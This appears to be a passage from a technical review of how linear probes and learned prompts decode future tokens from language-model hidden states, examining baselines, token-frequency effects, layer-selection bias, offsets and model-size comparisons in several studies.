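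The example also shows why a probe's training target and test target have to match. A probe trained on real text would learn to predict D in this context. It would be wrong every time on greedy output, even though D is the better prediction for real text. The marginalised prediction would fail in the same way, so it can't serve as an upper reference for Ma and Rui, who use greedy continuations.

A probe's accuracy is easiest to interpret alongside a baseline and an upper reference measured at the same positions. Pal and colleagues report a bigram baseline but don't estimate how well a single hidden state could predict the future token. *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference* reports an upper reference but no unigram or bigram score, so frequent tokens may account for much of its top-5 accuracies of 50% to 61%.

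### Frequent tokens and rank-based scores

Token frequency affects top-5 accuracy more than top-1. If the five most common tokens make up 4%, 4%, 3%, 3% and 2% of a text, a unigram model gets 4% top-1 accuracy and 16% top-5 accuracy. Each score therefore needs its own baseline, and Pal and colleagues' top-1 figure of 20.1% can't be compared with a top-5 result.

A 2026 forum post gives an idea of how strongly token frequency can affect ranks. In it, a self-described beginner fitted the Jacobian lens to GPT-2 and compared it with the logit lens on 60 prompts, using the median rank each lens gave to the model's own next token. Both lenses end with the same output step, which adds a fixed amount to each token's score regardless of context. Across the vocabulary, these amounts had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of token frequency, so common tokens start with an advantage.

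Removing the fixed amounts changed the median rank at the lowest layer from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens, out of about 50,000 tokens. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers before and after the correction. Frequency therefore didn't determine which lens did better, but it strongly affected the ranks.

In another test, the author kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the Jacobian lens's matrices, and the lens then beat the logit lens at 7 of the 11 layers. But it ranked only nine different tokens first over the 60 prompts, all filler such as commas and spaces. The lens had lost nearly all information about the context and improved its median rank by favouring common tokens.

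The post is weak evidence about the Jacobian lens because its author fitted the lens on 30 texts, and later on 150, while the original work used about 1,000. The correlation with frequency doesn't depend on that fit, because it comes from GPT-2's own output layer. Hidden-state probes also decode through the model's output layer, so they can inherit a similar advantage for common tokens. A vocabulary probe learns its own advantage for common tokens through b.

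A quick check for this problem is to count how many different tokens the probe ever ranks first. Dividing each predicted probability by the token's overall frequency is more informative. In the invented example from the first section, the probe gave "the" a probability of 0.18 and "York" 0.15. If "the" makes up 4% of all tokens and "York" 0.02%, those probabilities are 4.5 times the usual frequency for "the" and 750 times for "York". The hidden state therefore contains evidence for "York", even though the probe ranks "the" higher.

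### Sampling error and the choice of the best layer

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent test cases is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 29.2% on 1,000 positions, this is 1.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±2.8 points. The bigram baseline of 20.1% has an interval of about ±2.5 points. If the two scores came from separate samples, the difference of 9.1 points would have an interval of ±3.8 points. Both scores come from the same positions, so a researcher with the individual results could look only at the positions where exactly one method is right, which usually gives a narrower interval.

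The upper references are imprecise because they come from few texts. *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference* first computes marginalised predictions for 10 texts per task and scores the last 20 tokens of each, so each accuracy is based on 200 predictions. For an accuracy near 50%, the interval would be ±7 points if all 200 were independent, and it is wider because tokens from the same text are not independent. The comparison with the trained heads uses 50 texts, or 1,000 predictions.

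Choosing the best layer adds a bias that these intervals don't cover. The 29.2% is the highest of 28 accuracies, one per layer, and the highest of many noisy measurements tends to have a positive error. If every layer had a true accuracy of 27% and the errors at different layers were independent, the highest of the 28 measured values would on average be about two standard errors too high, or 29.8%.

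The real bias is probably well below 2.8 points. All layers use the same test positions, and neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. Layers with a much lower true accuracy also have little chance of scoring highest. The bigram model has no layers to choose from, so the comparison favours the probe slightly. But even after subtracting the full 2.8 points, the probe is 6.3 points ahead, which is more than sampling error would explain.

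Pal and colleagues could easily have avoided this bias by using 5,000 of their 100,000 training positions to choose the layer, then measuring accuracy at that layer on the 1,000 test positions.

Selecting the best layer can inflate a result more when the test set is small. For each model, Ma and Rui report the largest gap at any layer between a probe at the line break of a couplet and a probe one token later. With their 200 test couplets, the standard error of such a gap can be as high as 5 points. The largest of about two dozen independent gaps could then reach 10 points by chance, and their intervals don't correct for selecting the layer. The 11-point gap for Gemma-3-1B could therefore be mostly noise, but the 38-point gap for Gemma-3-27B is far too large to be.

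## Comparing layers: where accuracy peaks

The best layer for decoding a token may depend on how far ahead the token lies. Pal and colleagues report that accuracy in GPT-J peaks at the last layer for the next token (d = 1) and at layer 14 of 28 for the token after it (d = 2). In the running example, "New" would be easiest to decode from the last layer's state at "in", and "York" from the layer 14 state at the same word. Pal and colleagues take this as a sign that the middle layers encode information about later tokens.

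No layer could be a better source for the next token than the last, because the model's output layer predicts "New" from the last-layer state. The peak in the middle layers at d = 2 is more surprising, but Pal and colleagues report it only for the learned prompt, which decodes a hidden state by inserting it into a new run of GPT-J. They don't name the best layer for their linear probes.

The peak is also an average over 1,000 test positions, and single prompts can differ from it. When Pal and colleagues applied their visualisation tool to "Marty McFly from", the lowest layers at "from" gave places such as Australia and Boston. From around layer 6 the predictions pointed to a movie, and at layer 25 the tool showed "Back to the Future" with high confidence. So a state far above layer 14 was still useful for this prompt, although GPT-J could probably complete such a famous title from "Back to"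 alone.

### The linear probes at layer 14

Pal and colleagues don't give the linear probes' overall accuracy at layer 14, but it can be calculated from their breakdown by the length of the last context token. The hidden-state probe is 24.9% accurate on the 57.8% of test positions where that token is shorter than four characters, and 24.4% accurate on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 0.578 × 24.9% + 0.422 × 24.4% = 24.7%.

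| Decoder, d = 2 | Short last token | Longer last token | All positions, layer 14 | Reported best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 24.9% | 24.4% | 24.7% | 29.2% |
| Vocabulary probe | 26.5% | 23.9% | 25.4% | 27.5% |
| Handwritten prompts | 21.8% | 18.0% | 20.2% | 20.8% |
| Learned prompt | 46.9% | 52.1% | 49.1% | 48.4% |

The learned prompt provides a check on this calculation. Layer 14 is its best layer, so its last two figures should be equal, but they differ by 0.7 points, or seven test positions. Other entries in the same breakdown are also slightly inconsistent. For example, the hidden-state probe's listed accuracy on uppercase tokens without a leading space is 26.3%, but only 24 test positions end in such a token, and 26.3% of 24 is not a whole number. The estimates for layer 14 could therefore be off by about a point.

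Both linear probes seem to do better at another layer. The gap is 4.5 points for the hidden-state probe. If the probes at the two layers succeeded and failed independently, the 95% interval for this gap would be about ±3.9 points. They probably get many of the same positions right, which would narrow the interval.

The hidden-state probe very likely peaks somewhere other than layer 14, though its 29.2% is the best of 28 layers, and choosing the best could have added up to 2.8 points by luck. Subtracting all 2.8 would leave 1.7 points of the gap, which sampling error could explain, but the real bias is probably well below that maximum. For the vocabulary probe, the gap is only 2.1 points, and luck could account for all of it.

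The hidden-state probe plausibly peaks at a late layer, but the published numbers aren't enough to confirm this. Pal and colleagues write that reusing the model's own output layer, as this probe does, "marginally aids predictions at the latest layers". At layer 14 the hidden-state probe is 0.7 points behind the vocabulary probe. At its best layer it must be at least 1.7 points ahead, since the vocabulary probe never exceeds 27.5%. If it leads only at the latest layers, its peak must be there too. The remark could instead refer to d = 1, but the hidden-state probe's lead at that offset is 12 points, which is more than "marginally" suggests.

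### Why the learned prompt favours middle layers

Pal and colleagues decode the state at "in" after some layer l by running GPT-J on the ten vectors they trained for that layer. After layer l, they replace the state at the tenth position with the state from "in", and layers l + 1 to 28 process the new state. For d = 2, they append the token "New" and check whether GPT-J predicts "York" next.

This method treats the layers unequally because the position of "New" can receive information from the inserted state only through attention in the layers above l. The higher the layer a state comes from, the fewer of these layers remain.

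| State taken from and inserted after | Layers that built up the state | Layers in which "New" can attend to it |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 1 | 27 |
| Layer 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Layer 27 | 27 | 1 |
| Layer 28 | 28 | 0 |

A state inserted after layer 28 can't affect the prediction of "York", so the learned prompt predicts from its ten vectors and "New" alone. Its accuracy at d = 2 must therefore be the same as it would be without any hidden state, even if the last-layer state from "in" encodes "York" perfectly.

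Accuracy is also limited in the lowest layers, for a different reason. After layer 1, the state at "in" has been through only one round of attention to "Madison Square Garden". In the original run, the higher layers collect more information from those words. The new run doesn't contain them, so the remaining 27 layers have only the information that layer 1 collected from them.

These two limits alone can produce a peak in the middle layers. Suppose, for illustration, that accuracy were proportional to the number of layers that built up the state times the number that can still use it. The product l × (28 − l) is highest at l = 14. Real layers don't contribute equally, so the match with the reported peak may be a coincidence. Still, accuracy could peak at layer 14 even if another layer contained more information about "York". The handwritten prompts, which use the same kind of transplant,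 are within 0.6 points of their best accuracy at layer 14. The hidden-state probe, which involves no further processing by the model's layers, is 4.5 points below its best there.

The learned prompt's results are good evidence that middle-layer states contain information about the token at d = 2, but poor evidence that late-layer states contain less. The prompt's accuracy at layer 28 would be a useful baseline for the other layers, because it measures what the ten vectors and "New" achieve without the state. Pal and colleagues plot this value but don't discuss it.

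A fairer comparison would insert each layer's states at the same low layer, say layer 5, so that they all pass through the same later layers. Layers encode information differently, so each source layer would also need a trained linear map to convert its states to layer 5's format.

### Do late layers specialise in the next token?

A middle peak could also reflect a real change in the hidden states. Closer to the output layer, the model may use more of each state for the next token and overwrite information about later tokens. *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference* proposes this to explain why extra output heads on frozen models predict the token at d = 2 poorly.

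For evidence, the paper applies the logit lens to the state after each layer l, which gives an intermediate distribution p_l over the next token. The paper then measures how far p_l is from the model's final distribution p with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p_l ‖ p) = Σ p_l(v) log( p_l(v) / p(v) )

The sum runs over all tokens v and is zero when the two distributions are identical. In large models, the intermediate distributions come close to the final one at relatively early layers. The paper infers that these models have probably discarded information they would need to predict later tokens.

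The divergence shows how early the next token becomes readable, but not what happens to the rest of the information in the hidden state. A hidden state has thousands of dimensions, so the output layer may get "New" from a state that still encodes "York" in directions that barely affect the next-token scores.

The comparison between model sizes has a further weakness, because the output layer was never trained on states from the middle layers. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, note that the logit lens can be a poor proxy for the final prediction. A large divergence at layer 10 may only mean that layer 10 stores its prediction in another format. If larger models use the output layer's format over more of their depth, they will seem to settle on the next token earlier even if they don't. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement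 and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025), which also applied the logit lens to GPT-2, found that the correct next token forms roughly in the middle layers and that later layers raise its probability.

A more direct test is to check whether the decoder improves when it can use earlier layers. *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference* did this with four Pythia models, fine-tuned together with their extra heads. In one version, the head for d = 2 received only the state from the layer just below it. In the other, it received a learned weighted sum of the states from all the layers below.

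| Model | Top-5 accuracy at d = 2, one layer | Weighted sum of layers | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 56.2% | 59.0% | +2.8 |
| Pythia 1B | 61.8% | 62.3% | +0.5 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 62.9% | 64.2% | +1.3 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 66.7% | 65.9% | −0.8 |

Access to the lower layers helped the smallest model most and slightly hurt the largest. If late layers discarded information about later tokens, and larger models did so earlier, the largest model should have gained the most. However, each accuracy comes from 1,000 predictions and has an interval of at least ±3 points, so none of the changes is clearly different from zero. Fine-tuning could also have reversed some of the specialisation. The paper doesn't report which layers received the most weight, which would have been more informative than the accuracies.

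A layer that specialises in the next token would also keep information about a later token if the next one depends on it. English requires "a" before "banana" and "an" before "apple", so a model has to anticipate the noun to choose the article. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* trained hidden-state probes at every layer to predict this noun from the position just before the article (d = 2). The probes were most accurate in the late layers, where their top five predictions included the right word around 90% of the time. The three models have only 1 to 3 billion parameters and articles are a special case, but the result shows that linear probes for d = 2 do not always do best in the middle layers.

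### Layer profiles for other targets

Few studies have measured accuracy for later tokens at every layer. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) trained linear probes for d = 2 to 4 on Llama 2 7B, but only at layer 28 of 32. Czinczoll and colleagues probed up to 20 tokens ahead using only the last hidden state, and *Internal Planning in Language Models* gave its probes all layers at once. These designs can't show where accuracy peaks, and the first two would underestimate the available information if accuracy peaked in the middle layers.

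The sweeps that do exist have different targets and don't agree on a best depth:

| Source | Target | What happens across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues, learned prompt | Token at d = 2 | Accuracy peaks at layer 14 of 28 |
| *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* | Word after "a" or "an", d = 2 | Accuracy is highest in late layers |
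| Ma and Rui, general text | Token at d = 8 | Accuracy stays at the unigram level |
| Ma and Rui, last word of a line | Rhyme word of the next line | Accuracy peaks early, then declines |
| Ma and Rui, line break | Rhyme word of the next line | Accuracy is well above that of later positions in middle-to-late layers |
| *How Much is Left?* | Number of tokens still to come | Error falls in the middle third, then levels off |

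On general text, Ma and Rui's probes only match the unigram baseline at d = 8, so picking a best layer at that distance would be meaningless. Ma and Rui don't name a best layer for shorter distances.

Ma and Rui's rhyme experiments show that the layer where accuracy peaks also depends on the position of the hidden state. For example, when the first line ends in "fright" and the model ends the second with "night", probes for the rhyme word at "fright" do best in early layers and then get worse. Ma and Rui attribute this to the identity of "fright", which the hidden state contains from the start. A probe can learn from the training couplets that "night" is a likely partner, so the early peak doesn't mean that the model has already chosen "night".

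The profile differs at the line break because the token there is nearly the same in every couplet. Its embedding contains almost no information about the rhyme, so information about "fright" has to arrive through attention. In middle-to-late layers, probes at the last word and the line break are substantially more accurate than probes at the first words of the second line. An average over all positions in a text would combine these different profiles, and its peak might not describe any single kind of position.

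*How Much is Left?* predicts the number of tokens the model will still generate before its answer ends, rather than a future token. It uses a separate linear probe for each layer of one model, Qwen3-4B, on a set of school mathematics problems. The average error is high in the early layers, falls through the middle third and levels off in the upper third at around 80 tokens. The late layers show no sign of losing this information, although the model doesn't need it to choose most of its next tokens.

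The result may be smoother partly because the probe outputs a single number. It needs only one row of weights, where a vocabulary probe needs tens of thousands, so undertraining is much less of a problem. The paper also found that a probe on all layers together had a lower error than a probe on any single layer. Different layers therefore probably contain partly different information about the remaining length, some of which would be missed by choosing only the best layer. Using a nonlinear classifier, an earlier study by Shahout and colleagues found layers 8 to 15 most informative for the same kind of target. *How Much is Left?* concludes that the best layer depends on the set-up.

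### Can a fall in accuracy mean lost information?

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained vocabulary probes at every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, on 428,000 tokens of the Pile. These probes are the closest in design to a full sweep at d = 2, but their targets ranged only from the token three places back to the next token (d = 1).

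At most positions, the probes could decode the current and preceding tokens through many layers. At the last token of a name or a long word, accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers. In "Star Wars", for instance, the probes soon could not decode either "Star" or "Wars" from the state at "Wars". Accuracy also dropped this way at the last token of "northeastern", which Llama-2-7b splits into four tokens.

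The model evidently retained information about the names in its prompts. For the tests on names, Feucht and colleagues kept only factual prompts that the model completed correctly, and a correct completion depends on the name. They suggest that the early layers replace the separate tokens with a representation of the whole expression. A probe for "Star" would then fail even though the state represents *Star Wars*.

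*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an even clearer case. Its linear probes for the current token are very accurate in the earliest layers and least accurate around the middle. Accuracy partly recovers in later layers, then declines again near the end. Later layers can't get the token from earlier positions, because the model processed those positions without it, though they can make the token easier to guess. The recovery therefore implies that the middle-layer states still contained much of the information, in a form that a linear probe couldn't read well.

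Future tokens could go through the same kind of change. If a probe for "York" does worse at layer 25 than at layer 14, the model may have discarded "York", or it may have merged "New" and "York" into a representation of the city. A small nonlinear probe could help distinguish these cases. If it stays accurate at layer 25 where the linear probe fails, the information is still there. If it also fails, the question remains open, because the nonlinear probe may have had too little training data.

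### How to judge a claimed peak

Interpreting a layer number requires knowing how many layers the model has and how the researchers number them. Layer 14 is 50% of the way up GPT-J, while layer 28 is 88% of the way up Llama 2 7B. Pal and colleagues number GPT-J's layers from 1 to 28. Feucht and colleagues start at 0, so their layer 14 is the fifteenth, and *How Much is Left?* uses 0 for the embedding output. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* reports relative depth, which makes results easier to compare, but layers halfway up two models may still have different functions.

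The location of a peak needs its own confidence interval, separate from the intervals around each layer's accuracy. One way to get it is to resample the test documents with replacement many times and record the best layer each time. If the best layer falls between 11 and 19 in 95% of the samples, "layer 14" is too precise. Small differences between layers also require many test positions to detect. If exactly one of two layers' probes is right at 10% of positions, a one-point difference in accuracy needs about 3,800 independent positions before its interval excludes zero, and Pal and colleagues had 1,000.

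For a fair comparison, each layer also needs a probe of the same type and size, trained in the same way, but this isn't always enough. For GPT-2 Small, Pettyjohn and colleagues compared a full-size tuned lens with a variant that had a sixth of the weights. The two chose the same top token in 88.8% of cases at the last layer, but in only 56.7% at layer 0. A sweep with small decoders can therefore exaggerate how much accuracy rises with depth. Repeating it with a larger decoder at a few layers would show whether the accuracy curve keeps its shape.

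Researchers can use held-out documents to test the peak's location as well as its height, by finding the best layer in both sets. If the best layer were 14 in one set and 20 in the other, the data would support only a broad peak around the middle.

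## Comparing offsets: how fast accuracy falls

Probes usually do worse on more distant tokens, but how steep the decline looks depends heavily on the decoder's input. Pal and colleagues tested four decoders on GPT-J at d = 1 to 4. Each figure is the decoder's best result over the 28 layers, so the layer can differ between columns.

| Decoder | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
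| Hidden-state probe | 98.0% | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| Vocabulary probe | 85.7% | 27.5% | 19.4% | 14.7% |
| Learned prompt | 97.0% | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |
| Handwritten prompts | 97.0% | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |

### From one token ahead to four

The accuracies at d = 1 are high because Pal and colleagues kept only positions where GPT-J predicts the next token correctly, which excludes many positions in ordinary text. At the positions they kept, GPT-J usually gives the next token, such as "New", a much higher probability than any other, so even an imprecise copy of the last-layer state decodes to it. The filter doesn't make the following token, "York", equally easy to predict, so the drop from 98.0% to 29.2% exaggerates how much information the state loses over one step.

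The decline from d = 2 to d = 4 is a better measure. Both linear probes keep about 54% of their accuracy over these two steps. The hidden-state probe loses 10.2 points on the first step and 3.2 on the second. This suggests that the decline levels off, but the shape of the curve is uncertain because, with 1,000 test positions, the interval around the second loss would be about ±3.3 points if the two scores came from separate samples.

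Some of the 15.8% accuracy remaining at d = 4 probably comes from predicting frequent tokens. Punctuation makes up 19.0% of GPT-J's outputs at that offset. If a single mark accounted for a third of this, a probe that always predicted that mark would score about 6%. Without a unigram baseline, it is unclear how much of the probe's accuracy exceeds what such guessing would achieve.

Whether the main results use separately trained linear probes at d = 3 and d = 4 is an open question, but the figures suggest they very likely do. A probe trained for d = 2 would be right at d = 3 only when its guess happened to match the token one place later. That should be rare except with very common tokens and repeated symbols, so 19% accuracy is probably too high for such a probe. The decline is therefore very likely not just a result of using the wrong probe.

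The hidden-state probe is right only about half as often at d = 4 as at d = 2, but its surprisal, which here depends on GPT-J's probability for the probe's top token, falls slightly from 14.1 to 13.1. Its wrong answers must therefore have become more plausible. If right answers add almost nothing to the average surprisal, and the same layer is best on both accuracy and surprisal, wrong answers average about 20 at d = 2 and 16 at d = 4.

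A likely explanation is that the probe predicts common tokens when it has little evidence. GPT-J gives "the" at least a small probability in most contexts, but often gives almost none to a wrong, specific guess such as "Jersey".

### Supplying the tokens in between

The prompt methods don't decline like the probes because they receive more of the correct text at each offset.

| Offset | Target | Input to the linear probes | Input to the prompt methods |
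|---|---|---|---|
| d = 2 | "York" | State at "in" | State at "in", then "New" |
| d = 3 | "City" | State at "in" | State at "in", then "New York" |
| d = 4 | The token after "City" | State at "in" | State at "in", then "New York City" |

Accuracy with the handwritten prompts rises with distance, from 20.8% to 36.5%, because GPT-J can often predict the next token from the three tokens before it, even if it gets nothing useful from the transplanted state.

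The learned prompt's accuracy stays between 43.7% and 48.4%, but its lead over the handwritten prompts shrinks from 27.6 points at d = 2 to 10.4 at d = 4. This suggests that the appended tokens account for a growing share of its accuracy. The lead may also shrink because Pal and colleagues trained the learned prompts for d = 2. They write that this training "generalizes surprisingly well" to other offsets, which is less surprising given that GPT-J receives the correct tokens in between.

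A control that appends the same tokens but inserts a hidden state from an unrelated text could separate the two sources of information. If the learned prompt still scored 40% at d = 4, the correct hidden state would be adding only about 7 points.

The abstract's figure of "more than 48% accuracy" therefore comes from the learned prompt at d = 2, with "New" supplied, not from a linear probe.

Letting GPT-J generate the tokens in between would be a fairer test of distance, because its errors would then carry forward. If the steps at d = 2, 3 and 4 succeeded independently at the rates in the first table, the learned prompt would get all three tokens right in 48.4% × 43.7% × 46.9% = 9.9% of cases. The true share is probably higher, because correct predictions tend to cluster in easy passages. Still, this test might considerably shrink the learned prompt's large lead over the linear probes at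 d = 4.

Pal and colleagues also measured the learned prompt's accuracy on multi-token names, where future information might be strongest. Accuracy was 44%, 42% and 37% at d = 2, 3 and 4, no better than on the whole test set. They conclude that future information is not limited to long names. The result at d = 4 is hard to interpret, because few names are that long and the target may often be the word after the name. They don't report how many names they tested.

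### Eight tokens ahead on ordinary text

Ma and Rui tested longer offsets on their three largest models. Top-5 accuracy on ordinary text falls steadily as the offset grows, and at d = 8 it only matches the unigram baseline at every layer. Top-1 accuracy is lower but follows the same pattern.

This is good evidence that a typical hidden state doesn't contain strong information about the exact token eight places ahead, at least in a form these probes could learn to read. If it did, the probes at some layer should have been more accurate than guesses based on token frequencies.

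The state could still contain information about the token at d = 8 at a small minority of positions. If it made the token perfectly decodable at 1% of positions and contained nothing about it elsewhere, top-5 accuracy would rise by less than one percentage point. With intervals of at least ±0.5 points, Ma and Rui could miss an effect of this size.

Accuracy could also miss weak information. If a passage about New York raised the probability of "York" at d = 8 from 0.02% to 2%, common tokens would still outrank it and neither accuracy would change. Surprisal would show the increase if it were computed from the probability the probe gives to the correct token.

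The probes' limited training data may also explain the result. An undertrained probe can detect a strong signal at short distances but miss a weaker one further ahead. The same kind of probe decodes a rhyme word about eight positions ahead, so distance alone doesn't prevent decoding, but rhyme words come from a much smaller set of likely answers.

A hidden-state probe would help test whether the vocabulary probe was undertrained, because it would need 16 to 49 times fewer weights, depending on the model. If it also failed to beat the unigram baseline at d = 8, undertraining would be less likely to explain the vocabulary probe's failure.

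### Is accuracy a measure of information?

The perceptrons in *Internal Planning in Language Models* (revised 2026) did not get steadily worse as the offset grew. On the artificial grammar, their token accuracy was clearly above random guessing only at d = 1 and changed little at larger offsets. A second set of perceptrons, which predicted later last-layer states, had similar errors at every offset. The paper calls the results inconclusive.

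The perceptrons read the whole prefix rather than a single hidden state, so with 24 layers, up to 24 prefix tokens and 1,024 numbers per state, their input can reach about 590,000 numbers. A probe with a hidden layer of only 100 units would need about 59 million weights to read an input that large. The flat accuracy beyond d = 1 could therefore reflect the difficulty of training such a probe, and the paper lists the size of the inputs and targets as a practical limitation.

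Its broader objection is that a probe's score depends on how much the target varies. Suppose X is equally likely to take any of ten nonzero values. One target, Y₁, is always 0, while another, Y₂, equals X half the time and 0 otherwise.

| Target | Information that X gives about it | Best accuracy from X |
|---|---|---|
| Y₁ | 0 bits | 100% |
| Y₂ | 1.66 bits | 50% |

The probe does better on Y₁ although X contains no information about it. The same could happen with tokens. If the token eight places ahead were always a comma, a probe would be 100% accurate without using the hidden state.

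A unigram baseline handles this simple case, because it would also score 100% on Y₁. The objection is also less serious for offset comparisons on ordinary text, where token frequencies are about the same two and eight places ahead. It matters more in artificial tasks, where each position can have its own set of likely tokens.

The paper makes a related objection to a measure of information based on squared error: multiplying every target by 10 makes the measure 100 times as large, although the input predicts the target no better. The same problem arises when comparing hidden-state predictions by raw squared error, but it doesn't affect top-1 or top-5 accuracy.

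As an alternative, the paper estimates mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Hidden states have too many dimensions for a direct estimate, so it first compresses them:

1. One network compresses all the prefix states below the last layer into one of 256 codes. It learns to choose codes from which a second network can reconstruct the states as well as possible.
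2. Another pair of networks does the same for the last-layer state at a later position, with 64 codes.
3. The researchers count how often each prefix code a occurs together with each later code b.

The mutual information is then

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log( p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) )

where the sum runs over all pairs of codes. The researchers divide each value by the largest one in the same comparison, so the results show how information changes with distance but not how much there is in absolute terms.

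On the grammar task, mutual information is highest for the next token and falls to about a fifth of that value at d = 11. In the other task, path-finding, the prompt lists the connections in a graph, and the model has to write a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. In the short-path version, the two nodes between the start and the goal are at d = 2 and d = 3, and the prefix codes contain more information about the second node than the first. In the longer-path version, the information also stays comparatively high for later nodes.

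The design of the short task may explain this. The goal is connected to only two nodes, one on each correct path, so there are only two candidates for the node before it. The start is connected to at least four nodes, some of which lead to dead ends, so choosing the first node requires tracing the paths further. The paper suggests the model may work backwards from the goal. Whatever the mechanism, information about a token doesn't have to decrease with distance.

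A serious weakness of the compressed codes is that they may omit information about a later token even when the states contain it, because the compression keeps whatever helps most with reconstruction. For short paths, the prefix states contain about 591,000 numbers on average, while one of 256 codes can carry at most 8 bits. The reconstruction error is 75% of the size of the original states.

The paper tested the method on artificial data with known mutual information, and the estimates were in the right order even when unrelated prefixes shared a label. In the simplest version of the test, however, only the label varied, so the compression had nothing else to preserve. In ordinary text, the compression has to balance information about one later token against everything else in the prefix. The method is therefore better suited to comparing distances within a task than to showing that information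 is absent.

### Branching continuations

Accuracy falls with offset partly because a text can continue in many ways, and each choice affects what follows. Suppose the model's most probable token has probability c at every step, and choosing any other token changes every later token. Then, on text sampled from the model, always predicting the most probable next token gives the right token at offset d with probability cᵈ.

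| Probability of the top token, c | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 4 | d = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 36% | 13% | 1.7% |

With c = 0.6, always predicting a common token would probably do better than 1.7% at d = 8. Branching alone could therefore reduce a probe's accuracy to the unigram baseline. Accuracy on real text falls more slowly, because different branches often lead back to the same words.

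Pal and colleagues' results fit this explanation. At d = 2, 3 and 4, the learned prompt's accuracy rises steeply with the model's confidence, and positions where the model is confident usually have fewer plausible continuations.

Ma and Rui's greedy targets remove the randomness, but a future token can still be hard to predict from the hidden state. If the token after "in" has a 51% probability of being "New" and a 49% probability of being "the", greedy output always continues with "New". The hidden state may still represent both options almost equally, which gives a probe little basis for predicting "York" over a word that would follow "the".

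The marginalised prediction shows how much of a decline on sampled text comes from branching. Suppose its accuracy falls from 70% at d = 2 to 50% at d = 3, while the probe's falls from 35% to 25%. The probe is half as accurate as the marginalised prediction at both offsets, so branching can account for the whole decline. If the probe's accuracy fell to 10% instead, part of the decline would need another cause.

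The exact calculation soon takes too much compute, but sampling, say, 200 continuations of each context and recording the most common token at each offset gives an approximation. The same samples cover d = 2 and d = 8.

### Computation the model has not yet done

A context can determine a later token before the model has computed it. Suppose a text reads "17 × 24 = 408, and half of that is 204". At the equals sign, the model only needs to produce "408". It can compute "204" later, once "408" and "half of that is" are both in the text. A probe for "204" at the equals sign could therefore fail even if the model were certain to write this sentence.

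A researcher could isolate this cause by comparing the sentence with one that repeats the first result, such as "17 × 24 = 408, and to repeat, that is 408", worded so that both final numbers are at the same offset. If the probe could decode the repeated "408" but not "204", the extra calculation would be a likely reason. The two sentences would have to be equally predictable to the model, because otherwise branching could produce the same difference.

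The type of decoder matters here too. A linear probe can read a result that is already in the state, but it can't do much further computation. The learned prompt passes the state through more of GPT-J's layers, which may finish a calculation that was incomplete in the state. Its higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that the state already contained the answer.

### The right word in the wrong place

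Exact-position scoring also lowers accuracy, because it marks a probe wrong if it predicts the right word one place too early or too late. Two continuations of "Madison Square Garden is located in" show the problem:

| Continuation | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 | d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "New York City" | New | York | City | | |
| "the city of New York" | the | city | of | New | York |

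Suppose the hidden state at "in" fully encodes the location, and the probe for d = 2 predicts "York". The prediction is correct if the model writes "New York City" but wrong if it writes "the city of New York", where "York" appears three positions later than predicted. The hidden state may contain the same information about the location in both cases.

In the "Marty McFly from" example of Pal and colleagues, the state at "from" gives "1984 Back to the" two layers below the layer where it gives "Back to the Future". The lower-layer prediction matches "Back to the Future" at none of the four positions, although its last three words are the title's first three, each one place late.

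Uncertainty about a word's position probably grows with distance, because every optional word shifts all the words after it. If "York" is certain to appear but equally likely at any of ten positions, a well-calibrated probe should give it only a 10% probability at each. A common token could outrank it at every position, and "York" would then never count as a correct prediction, even though the model was certain to use it.

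A more lenient score could count a prediction as correct if the token appears anywhere in the next five positions. This would need a new baseline, because common tokens benefit most. If "the" makes up 4% of a text and its occurrences are independent, it appears at least once in about 18% of five-token windows. The lenient score also can't distinguish a state that encodes only the topic from one that encodes word order, so it should be reported alongside exact-position accuracy.

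## Comparing model sizes: whether larger models hold more

Larger language models predict text better, so their hidden states might also contain more information about later tokens. No one appears to have published a direct test, which would train the same kind of probe at d = 2 or more, on ordinary text, for several sizes of one model family. Pal and colleagues tested only GPT-J-6B, and Ma and Rui ran their general-text probes only on the largest model of each family. The evidence on size therefore comes from studies of extra output heads, rhyme words and internal features, and in most of these comparisons the models also differ in something besides size.

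### What else changes with size

Larger models usually have wider hidden states, which give a probe more weights. In Pythia, a family that EleutherAI trained on the same data at every size, the hidden state has 512 numbers in the 70-million-parameter model and 2,560 in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a vocabulary probe has about 26 million weights for the smaller model and 129 million for the larger. The larger probe can combine more evidence but also overfits more easily, so the difference in probe size could bias the comparison toward either model.

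Models from different families can also differ in vocabulary size. Feucht and colleagues chose to probe Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b because of this difference: their vocabularies have about 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The two models' hidden states are equally wide, but the probe for Llama-3-8b needs four times as many weights and has an average of 3 training examples per token, compared with 13 for Llama-2-7b.

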